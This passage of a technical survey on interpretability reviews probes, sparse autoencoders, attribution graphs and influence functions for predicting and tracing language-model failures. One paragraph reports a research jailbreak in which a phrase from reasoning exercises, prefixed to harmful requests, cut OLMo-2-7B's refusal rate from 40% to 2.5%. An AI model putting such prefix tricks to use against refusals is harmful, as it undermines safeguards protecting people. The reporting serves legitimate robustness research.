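
Counterfactual simulation requires a correct description of how the model solves the task. Writing one is feasible when the task is picking one of two names, but a bank's assistant answers many kinds of questions, and nobody has a causal model for most of them. The search for *Q* also assumes that the model represents the variable linearly, which is not always true.

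MMLU allows only a limited description because its 57 subjects, which include abstract algebra and international law, share only the multiple-choice format. The researchers could therefore locate only the position of the chosen option. A model that retrieves the wrong fact about a treaty may still carry its wrong choice to the output in the usual way, so checking that last step won't reveal the mistake. On the original MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and plain confidence scored 0.810.

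The method behind the near-perfect result on names needs the expected position to decide which name each altered prompt should produce. The paper allows testers to take this position from either the prompt or the model's answer. A tester who works it out from the prompt already knows the right answer and has nothing left to predict, so only the version based on the model's answer would help with questions that have no answer key.

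Compute is a further obstacle, since every answer requires *k* more runs of the model. For this reason, the researchers did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-weight model. On a 13-billion-weight model, with the original city prompts, it scored 0.877, compared with 0.649 for the best confidence score. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on larger models with shifted prompts.

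### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

A competition launched in 2026 poses the same problem for olympiad mathematics, where nobody can write down the model's procedure in advance (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, 2026). Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as rewording. They must predict whether the model will also solve the changed versions. The label is "not robust" if the model fails on most of them.

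Mathematicians write each solution as a short program to produce many variants with known answers. For example, one problem gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment. The program takes the sides as inputs and applies the theorems in order, so the organisers can change the numbers and compute the new answer. They can also rename variables, insert irrelevant information, add typos, move the problem to a different setting, or remove a premise so that the problem has no solution.

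Štefánik and colleagues give examples of models failing on such variants. GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another fell from 60% to 30% after typos were added. These are selected cases, and every percentage is a multiple of ten. If each comes from ten runs, Gemini's fall from six correct answers to three could easily be chance.

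The organisers tested two baseline methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A probe on the last token of the problem, at whichever layer worked best, classified 58.37% of cases correctly (±7.5 percentage points). A classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned reached 69.23% (±10.13 points). Guessing would give 50%. Given the reported margins, the probe is barely distinguishable from guessing, and it is uncertain which method is better. The uncertainty method also uses more information, because it draws on the model's reasoning, while the probe uses only activations from before the reasoning starts.

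The organisers plan to use 150 problems for development and 30 secret ones for the test. With eight models, the test would have about 240 cases, so chance alone could move a score by about six points in either direction, and by more if cases based on the same problem tend to have the same label. The organisers also leave out borderline cases, in which a model solves the original problem only some of the time or the variants do not consistently reduce its accuracy. A deployer would have to deal with those too.

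A winning entry would not necessarily show that predicting failures requires access to a model's internals, because the rules also allow token probabilities and black-box statistics. In the version described on the competition's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, each case uses one of two models, one that passed every robustness check and one with a verified weakness. An entrant could therefore do well by learning to tell the two models apart instead of judging their reasoning. This approach would be less useful with the paper's labels, which also depend on the problem and the type of change.

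Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026. Until it appears, the only scores available are those of the two starting methods.

### When the probe itself meets new data

A probe is trained on its own data, so distribution shift can affect it even if it doesn't affect the model being monitored. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training more than 2,000 probes in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They kept the test questions fixed and made the probes' training data less and less similar to those questions.

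Their measure is how much the remaining answers improve when a system withholds its most doubtful answers first. A score of 1 means that the system withholds the worst answers in the ideal order, 0 is no better than withholding answers at random, and a negative score is worse. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on short-answer questions. The last column uses the probability that the model assigned to its whole answer, which needs no training.

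| Probe's training data | Middle-layer probe | Final-layer probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

On Llama, the middle-layer probe beat the answer probability only when its training data came from the same dataset as the test. On the second model, Gemma-2-9B, it did not beat the answer probability even then. Only one probing method beat the answer probability on short answers after a shift on either model. It did so by 0.02, on Llama, under the mildest shift.

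Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence became much less reliable under distribution shift, but they tested a different kind of shift. They changed the prompts that the model had to answer, which can make the model confident in wrong answers. Stacey and colleagues changed only the probe's training data. Answer probability needs no training data, so this change could not lower its score. A deployed system may face both kinds of shift at once, which neither experiment measures.

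Neither the middle-layer probe nor answer probability worked well for long answers. The probe scored 0.32 on familiar data and no more than 0.12 after a shift, while answer probability scored about zero throughout. Part of the trouble was the label, an automatic measure of factual consistency. Probes trained with another language model's grades generalized better to new long-answer datasets.

Stacey and colleagues also investigated why probes fail. Fresh probes trained on the new data did well, so the activations still contained information about errors. But the relationship between that information and the activations had changed, and the old weights no longer fitted. Averaging activations over all the tokens of an answer worked better than using one token, and middle layers carried over to new data better than the final one. The choice of layer makes a modest difference in the first row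 of the table but a large one further down, so a developer who tests a probe on familiar data would have little reason to choose the layer carefully.

Published claims about robust probes are hard to compare. Among the earlier papers Stacey and colleagues surveyed, no two used the same combination of shifted datasets, and 46% left out a strong baseline that needs no training, such as answer probability.

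Other studies found similar problems outside question answering. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes grading the proficiency of language learners performed 37.9% worse on unfamiliar data, apparently because they had learned the topics and languages of the training essays. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's models perform poorly on very long prompts and multi-turn conversations. A bank that trains a probe on single questions could therefore miss failures in long conversations.

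Probes can still predict failures when the inputs change but the task keeps its structure. In *Legible Failures*, a probe fitted once predicted failures better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested, whether the change was to the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material. Its advantage averaged 0.100, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.065 to 0.136. The model had to match people with obligations in every version, so these shifts are much milder than a change from trivia questions to summaries.

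### New combinations of familiar features

Probes can also fail because of superposition. For example, an activation of two numbers might store three features, "French", "polite" and "about money", as directions spaced evenly around a circle. The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. An engineer trains a probe for French on polite messages, some in French and the others about money.

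| Message | Activation | French? | Probe's total | Probability of French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French and polite (training) | (0.5, 0.87) | Yes | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Polite and about money (training) | (−1, 0) | No | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| French and about money (new) | (0.5, −0.87) | Yes | 0 | 0.50 |

With the weights (1.5, 0.87), which point from the second training activation to the first, the probe separates the training messages easily. It does no better than chance on a French message about money. Both features appeared in the training data, but no training message combined their two directions.

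*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies this kind of failure by leaving one pair of features out of training and testing on that pair. When there were more features than dimensions, both linear probes and sparse autoencoders failed. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and they failed even when given the true features as training labels. A slower search for the few features that best explain each activation did recover the features.

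### Do sparse-autoencoder features make better probes?

If each dictionary feature stands for one concept, a probe built from a few relevant features should have fewer coincidental patterns to learn. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they ran the activations through an autoencoder, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a linear probe to those features.

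They compared two toolkits, one with only ordinary probing methods and one that also included the autoencoder probes. For each task, they picked each toolkit's best method on validation data and measured it on separate test data. This avoids the common mistake of trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever does best on the test. With the larger toolkit, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly worse than with ordinary methods alone. The autoencoder probes gave no meaningful gain when examples were few or one answer was rare. In a direct comparison with some of the training labels flipped, the autoencoder probes did not beat ordinary probes either.

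Eight tasks had shifted test sets, such as prompts in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Ordinary probes generally did better here too. Kantamneni and colleagues wondered whether irrelevant features were the cause. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the eight features chosen for a smaller probe included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank the features by relevance and kept only the top one. The AUROC on shifted data rose by only 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on a second. Readable features let the researchers spot and remove a spurious correlation, which is hard to do with 4,096 unlabelled weights.

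Results on single features are more mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looks for signs that a model can tell whether a question is answerable. On familiar data, the best single features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. On new datasets, results varied widely, and some features did well where the probes failed. Finding those features required labelled examples from the new data, which a deployer facing an unexpected shift would not have.

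Image models provide the clearest positive result. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers built on autoencoder features did better on shifted images than classifiers built on the original activations. The researchers suspect that first training the autoencoders on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, made the classes easier to learn. Some of the advantage may therefore come from this extra training rather than from splitting the activations into features.

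## Attribution: tracing a failure to the prompt, to internal steps and to training data

Suppose a probe gives Phi-4's reply to the reworded bookshelf problem a 20% chance of being right. The engineer knows to distrust the reply but not what to fix. Attribution methods look for the cause of the failure in the prompt, the model's internal steps or its training data. A tester can test parts of the prompt with only black-box access, but needs white-box access to trace a failure through the model's internal steps and access to the training data to trace it to that data.

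### Parts of the prompt

The simplest method is to take parts of the prompt out. In a deletion test, the tester does the following:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record the probability of the wrong answer.
2. Remove one word or sentence and run the model again.
3. Take the drop in probability as that part's score, put the part back, and move on to the next.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a maths problem with probability 0.6, and removing the sentence "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" from the prompt lowers that probability to 0.1. The sentence then scores 0.5, the difference between the two. A tester who can't see the probabilities can estimate them by sampling many replies with and without the sentence and counting the wrong ones.

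Deletion tests fail when two parts of a prompt have the same effect. If a prompt contains two misleading hints and either is enough to cause the error, removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero. Removing sentences in pairs would expose the hints, but a prompt of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs, and some errors may involve more than two sentences. Deletion can also create the unnatural prompts that Lee and colleagues warn about. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, make the same point about images, where altering pixels may lower the score only because the network has never seen such a picture.

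With white-box access, a tester can instead calculate the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how much the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. This takes a single run, but it fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature's strength goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At a strength of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the feature is entirely responsible for the output.

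Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, gets around this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral input to the real one. Let *x* be the input, *x′* the neutral input, known as the baseline, and *F* the output to be explained. The score of the *i*th number in the input is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

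where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

The prompt with two misleading hints shows the difference. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of the hints, from 0 to 1, and let the probability of the wrong answer be $F=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$. $F$ is 1 when both hints are at full strength, and it stays at 1 when either one is removed. The gradient for the first hint is $1-x_2$, which is 0 at the input. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both strengths equal α, so the gradient is 1 − α. At α = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the gradient is 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, which averages 0.5. Each hint therefore scores 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the difference between $F$ at the input and $F$ at the baseline. Integrated gradients always have this property, which is called completeness.

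In a language model, each token's input is a list of numbers that the model looks up, and the token's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a list of zeros as the baseline for text and a black picture for images. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps along the path are enough to get within 5% of the exact value, but the choice of baseline was still an open question. A point halfway between a list of zeros and the list for "Paris" does not correspond to any word, so this method also tests the model on inputs that did not occur in training.

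Two reasonable methods can also divide the credit differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because the second is never the smaller one on the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the numbers from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every order, gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the preference is somewhat subjective, but they argued that integrated gradients were the only method to meet certain mathematical requirements. Other researchers later found counterexamples to those claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) describe this history in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* and prove uniqueness under four other sets of requirements. Such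 proofs establish that the method assigns credit consistently, but a tester still has to check whether the scores help to explain a failure.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

For image models, researchers usually display attributions as a saliency map, which shades the pixels with the highest scores. These maps often look convincing because they highlight the object in the picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some maps highlight the object regardless of what the model has learned.

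"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports two tests on image classifiers. The first replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputed the saliency map after each layer. The second shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it could only guess on new pictures. A map that explains what a model has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

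Plain gradient maps changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map in both cases. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. An engineer using it to debug a classifier would mostly see the outlines of the picture.

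With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several groups of layers had become random, and the sizes of the scores still followed a similar pattern. But the signs of the scores, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class, lost all relation to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline and the pattern of sizes persist partly because the formula multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, so a map of a white digit on a black background will show the digit for almost any network.

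*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the original test depends on the images used. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. This time guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and it passed the test because its maps differed from those of a random network. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful. But when an image shows one object on a plain background, a good map and an edge detector will highlight the same thing, so the map is little evidence of whether the method works.

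The same check would work on a language model. If a tool highlights the same words after an engineer scrambles the weights, it is picking out words that look important in any prompt. Even when a tool passes, the engineer still needs to confirm its results by editing the prompt. If the tool attributes a wrong answer to the sentence about cats, the engineer can replace that sentence with another irrelevant one of the same length, then add the cat sentence to new problems and see whether errors become more common. Replacing the sentence is better than deleting it because deletion often makes the prompt unnatural.

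Scores for single words can still mislead when the cause is a property of the whole sentence. For example, the grammar shortcut that Shaib and colleagues planted depends on a sentence pattern, which stays intact when any one word is replaced with another of the same type. For a question about Paris, a map of these scores would probably highlight "Paris", which is correct but would not reveal the shortcut.

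### Steps inside the model

In the bookshelf experiment described earlier, the engineer used activation patching, which overwrites one activation with another saved from a different prompt. Researchers can map a circuit, the small set of components that does a particular job, by repeating this for every component of a model. They can also do the reverse, putting an activation from a failing run into a successful one, to find the components the model can't do without. This reverse test can miss components that can substitute for each other, just as deletion tests miss duplicate hints.

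In an early use of patching to look for weak points, *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) examined how GPT-2 Small completes three-letter acronyms such as "Chief Executive Officer (CE". The model has 117 million weights and 144 attention heads, each of which separately selects the earlier tokens it draws on. The researchers replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt that had a different third word. They did not use the common shortcut of setting outputs to zero or adding noise, because either can put the model in a state it would never normally reach. They then measured how far the correct letter's lead over the highest-scoring wrong letter fell, and found that three heads had the largest effect.

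They then used gradients to search for third words that the model got wrong, and collected 1,000 failures. Words beginning with A were about six times as common among the failures as in the original data, and words beginning with S were about three times as common. One of the three heads accounted for most of the error by raising the score of the letter Q. The researchers calculated this from the head's direct contribution to each letter's score, and left repairing the fault to later work. Repairing it would have been the better test, because other components can compensate when a head changes.

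### Attribution graphs

Patching a head shows that it matters but not what information it passes on. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, are meant to show both. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

1. Train a second network to imitate the neurons in every layer of the model. It uses features, each of which often stands for something a person can recognise, and only a few of them are active at a time. A feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones.
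2. Run the model on a prompt, and record which features are active and which earlier tokens each attention head draws on. Hold that attention pattern fixed, and add correction terms, called error nodes, wherever the imitation is inexact. The combined system then gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to every later feature and to the output.
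4. Remove the features and links that contribute little to the output.
5. Label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Fixing the attention pattern keeps the third step simple because the direct effects between features become linear. If feature *s* has the strength $a_s$ and the connection from *s* to *t* has the weight $w_{s\to t}$, the link between them is

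$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The total input to *t* is the sum of its incoming links, and *t* becomes active if that total passes a threshold.

Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers convert the links into each feature into shares that add up to 1, ignoring their signs, then multiply the shares along every path to the output. If one feature supplies half the input to a second, and the second supplies 40% of the input to the answer, that path contributes 20%. With *S* as the table of all shares, the total over paths of every length is

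$$S+S^2+S^3+\dots=(I-S)^{-1}-I$$

where *I* is the table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Keeping only the most influential features typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

Without its error nodes, the imitation is fairly rough. The largest version for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a test limited to tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The error nodes make the two agree on one prompt, but the imitation may still compute the answer differently, so the last step, intervening in the original model, is essential.

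### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku invents an answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, using 30 million features. One of their cases is a familiar failure. The model names "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who did not write it. Yet when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replies that it can't find a record of such a person.

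The graph for the Batkin question contained "can't answer" features, which promote declining to answer. They received input from features that fire on almost any chat prompt, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names further strengthened the "can't answer" features. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for a known person or a known answer suppressed both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features, and the model replied "Basketball".

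To illustrate how this could work with invented numbers, suppose a "can't answer" feature activates when its total input is above 0. For Batkin, the chat features contribute 3 and the unfamiliar-name features contribute 1, so the total is 4 and the model declines to answer. For Jordan, the chat features still contribute 3, but the unfamiliar-name features contribute 0 and the known-person features contribute −5. The total is −2, so the feature stays off and doesn't stop the model from answering.

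The researchers checked the mechanism by changing features in the model itself. When they strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the same features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave an uncertain response such as "Hypothetical".

Karpathy's name activated several of the known-person and known-answer features, though less strongly than Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. Apparently his name was enough to trigger an answer, and the model, which had not learned any of his papers, produced a plausible guess. The name of Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, activated none of the known-answer features, and the model said it could not name a paper.

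Contrary to expectation, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline. Many of the interventions also had an interesting effect only when they were large compared with the features' normal strengths. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify and that the published cases are the successes. The figure is a rough guide, since it is a judgement by the people who built the method, working on one model. When a graph gives such insight, a trained user generally understands the overall picture within one or two hours, but checking it takes longer.

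Some of the failures come from holding attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model in which of three years the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B. The graph traced the answer to the token "B" in the prompt but did not show how the model picked 1945 over the other years, because the model did this through its attention patterns. If the model answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, a graph like this would not show the mistake.

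Other failures come from the error nodes, which have no inputs and no readable meaning. When the researchers gave the model a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace the reply back any further. The imitation learns from ordinary text, so it is likely to be least accurate on unusual prompts. This is a serious drawback for studying robustness, since unusual prompts are often the ones that make a model fail.

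Later work has made the method much easier to use. In May 2025, Anthropic released software that builds the graphs for popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). According to Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have worked together to replicate and extend the results.

Future graphs may also use different building blocks. Ameisen and colleagues found their features more interpretable than a model's neurons, even after ignoring the neurons' weak outputs. In November 2026, however, Tigges and colleagues reported that AI-written descriptions fit the neurons of a newer model quite well. Graphs built from a model's own neurons would not depend on an imitation of them, but they would still need a way to explain attention.

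An intervention that changes the output as predicted is good evidence for one link in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature. Longer chains are less reliable because differences between the imitation and the original model build up from layer to layer. For a deployer, predicting new failures would be a more useful confirmation. If Claude 3.5 Haiku invents papers because it partly recognises a name, it should do so more often for well-known people whose papers it can't correctly name than for people absent from its training data. A tester could check this with black-box access.

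A simple graph can also be falsely reassuring. A model usually runs several mechanisms in parallel, and a graph may show a harmless one and miss the one that causes failures. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss important computations in a safety audit, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious should be only slightly more confident that the model is safe.

### Examples in the training data

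The graph for the Karpathy question indicates how the model went wrong, but not which training texts led it to answer because a name was familiar. In principle, a developer could find out by removing one text, retraining the model and asking the question again, then repeating this for every text. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing each text without retraining.

Let *L(z)* be the model's error on a training example *z*, and *L(q)* its error on a query *q*, meaning a prompt together with a particular reply. Suppose the developer gave *z* slightly more weight in training. The best weights for the model would shift a little, and the error on *q* would change at the rate

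$$-\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and *H* is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average training error curves in every direction. To trace a failure, the developer includes the wrong reply in *q*. A negative value then means that more of *z* would make the wrong reply more likely, so *z* may have contributed to the failure.

The Hessian matters because a training example can shift the weights further in a direction where the error curves gently. In a model with two weights, the curvature might be 4 for the first and 0.5 for the second, with a query gradient of (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (2, 0) and example B has (0, 1). Without the Hessian, A looks twice as influential as B, with a value of −2 against −1. Dividing by the curvature gives −0.5 for A and −2 for B, so B is more influential.

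The full Hessian of a language model is too large to compute because it has one entry for every pair of weights. A model with 67 million weights, which is small by current standards, needs about 4.5 quadrillion entries. At four bytes each, they take up 18,000 terabytes, and the formula requires inverting the whole matrix. The crudest approximation is to assume that the curvature is the same in every direction, which reduces the formula to the dot product of the two gradients. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project that fine-tunes models as tutors for low-resource languages, used this version and found that most of its training examples reduced the error on held-out ones. Other methods, such as K-FAC, keep some information about curvature by approximating the Hessian one layer at a time.

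These approximations do not exactly answer the original question. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the average error, but developers usually stop training a large model before then. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how a model learns grammar, notes that in practice they approximate how the model would respond to a small change from its current state, not the result of retraining without an example. They can also miss redundancy in the training data. If fifty sentences teach the same rule, removing one has almost no effect, but removing all fifty might have a noticeable one.

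For these reasons, the researchers checked their results by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences left out. They point out that this would be impractical at a larger scale, and that even if the check succeeds, the scores may not predict how large the effect of retraining will be.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to test the methods. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, with controlled splits of the data, and compared three approximations on grammar and factual knowledge. On average, the examples the methods ranked as influential were relevant to the output. But they did not always contain the property in question, and both the share of relevant examples and the kind of relevance differed between grammar and facts. A developer looking for a bad pattern in the top-ranked texts might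 therefore find nothing wrong.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces undesirable behaviour to training data using gradients with respect to the model's activations instead of its weights. This takes much less computation, because an activation contains thousands of numbers while a model has billions of weights. The paper reports that the method identified the training examples responsible for such behaviour, and even the phrases within them. That level of detail would help a developer decide what to delete, but a retraining test is still needed before treating a high-scoring phrase as the cause.

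### Planting the cause

Researchers can also start with a suspected cause, put it into the training data and see whether the failure follows. Shaib and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier, which gave each subject area its own sentence pattern. They used facts about 10,225 subjects from a dataset based on Wikipedia, covering places, people, organisations and creative works. A fact about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France." They ran the experiment on OLMo-2 models of three sizes.

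| Model size (billions of weights) | Familiar pattern | Another area's pattern | Paraphrase of familiar pattern | Paraphrase of another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 13 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The table gives accuracy for the instruction-tuned versions of the models. A larger model handled paraphrases of the familiar pattern better, but it was no more robust when the pattern came from another area. The versions without instruction tuning had the same weakness.

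The sentences are deliberately vague so that words such as "located" don't give away the subject area. This isolates the effect of grammar but makes the test less like real use, where the words in a question usually make clear what the user wants. Paris has "a fundamental association" with many things, so the grammatical pattern may be the only clue that the sentence is about a country. In that case, it is reasonable for a model to rely on the pattern.

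The evidence from models without this special training is weaker. When Shaib and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy fell from 0.69 on familiar patterns to 0.36 on unfamiliar ones. They call this result speculative because they could not confirm that OpenAI had used the relevant dataset in training. Their sorting method is also a problem. They counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it did not, then measured accuracy on reworded versions of the same patterns. A pattern that is difficult for some other reason would also be counted as unfamiliar, so some of the drop would appear even if grammar played no part.

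Shaib and colleagues also tried to exploit the shortcut. They took a phrase from a set of reasoning exercises, which contains no refusals, and put it before 1,000 harmful requests. OLMo-2-7B's refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5%. When they replaced the phrase's main words with synonyms but kept the grammar, the rate was 35.7%, so the particular words seem to have mattered much more than the grammar. Phrases from mathematics exercises raised the refusal rate in most of the versions they tried.

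To confirm that a pattern in the training data causes a failure, a developer can fine-tune two copies of a model on the same facts, one with the suspected pattern in the data and one with the pattern broken up. Here, the second copy would see every kind of fact in every kind of sentence. If only the first copy fails when the sentences change, the pattern is the cause. Developers can afford this test for fine-tuning but rarely for pre-training. It can also give a false alarm, because a pattern strong enough to cause a failure in a purpose-built dataset may be too weak to do so in a commercial model's mixed training data.

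## Translating activations into features and words

The attribution graph for the Karpathy question is understandable only because Anthropic's researchers had labelled its features. The table compares four of the methods researchers use to decode activations.

| Decoder | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | An activation from an earlier layer | The model's output layer scores it as if it came from the last layer | A ranked list of tokens |
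| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A small network rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary | Numbered features and their strengths |
| Activation oracle | An activation and a question | A language model trained to read activations answers the question | An answer in words |
| Natural-language autoencoder | An activation | A language model trained to describe activations writes a description | A few short passages of text |

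### The logit lens

A model's output layer stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its list with the last layer's activation. The logit lens uses the same lists on the activation $h_l$ from an earlier layer *l*. If $W_U$ is the table of all the lists, the lens gives the probabilities

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_l)$$

Suppose an engineer applies the lens to Phi-4 at the last token of the reworded bookshelf problem, to which the model replied that it lacked information. If "188" is the top prediction at a middle layer and disappears later, the model had probably computed the answer and then lost it. If "188" never appears, the engineer learns much less, because the model may represent the number in a form that the output layer can't decode. This problem is particularly common in early layers, and tuned versions of the lens reduce it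 by fitting a small correction for each layer.

The lens can also describe activations only with tokens, so its output might include "customer", "bank" and "owes" without indicating who owes money to whom. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that sparse autoencoders have a similar limit because they also describe every activation with a fixed vocabulary.

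### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its vocabulary from the model's activations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, studied one that rewrites activations of 3,584 numbers from Gemma-2-9B as combinations of 16,384 features. Typically fewer than 1% of the features are active at once. The first half, the encoder, calculates a strength for every feature from the activation *x*:

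$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts both tables of weights, *W*, and both lists of constants, *b*, to make a loss small. A common choice is

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

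The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between them.

The three-feature example from the discussion of probes shows where reconstruction error comes from. The directions are (1, 0) for "French", (−0.5, 0.87) for "polite" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "about money". Suppose the encoder and decoder both use these directions and all constants are zero. A message whose only feature is "French" has the activation (1, 0). The encoder's totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ReLU leaves "French" at strength 1 and sets the other two to zero, and the decoder returns (1, 0) exactly.

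A polite French message has the activation (0.5, 0.87), and the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The autoencoder finds the right two features, but at half their true strength, so the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), only half of the original activation. In a real model, the missing part could include whatever caused a wrong answer, and the list of features would not show it. A concept that was rare in the autoencoder's training text may also have no feature.

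### How features get their labels

An autoencoder's features come with numbers but no names. If feature 582 fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", a person can see that it responds to spelling mistakes, but nobody has time to do this for 16,384 features. Researchers therefore use language models to write and grade the labels:

1. Run the original model on a large body of text and record how strongly the feature fires on each token.
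2. Show passages that activate the feature to a language model, the explainer, and ask what they have in common.
3. Give the label to a second model, the scorer, with a mixture of passages, and ask which ones activate the feature.
4. Score the label by how often the scorer is right.

The same approach works for neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter explainer model and used it to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that its descriptions score about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics.

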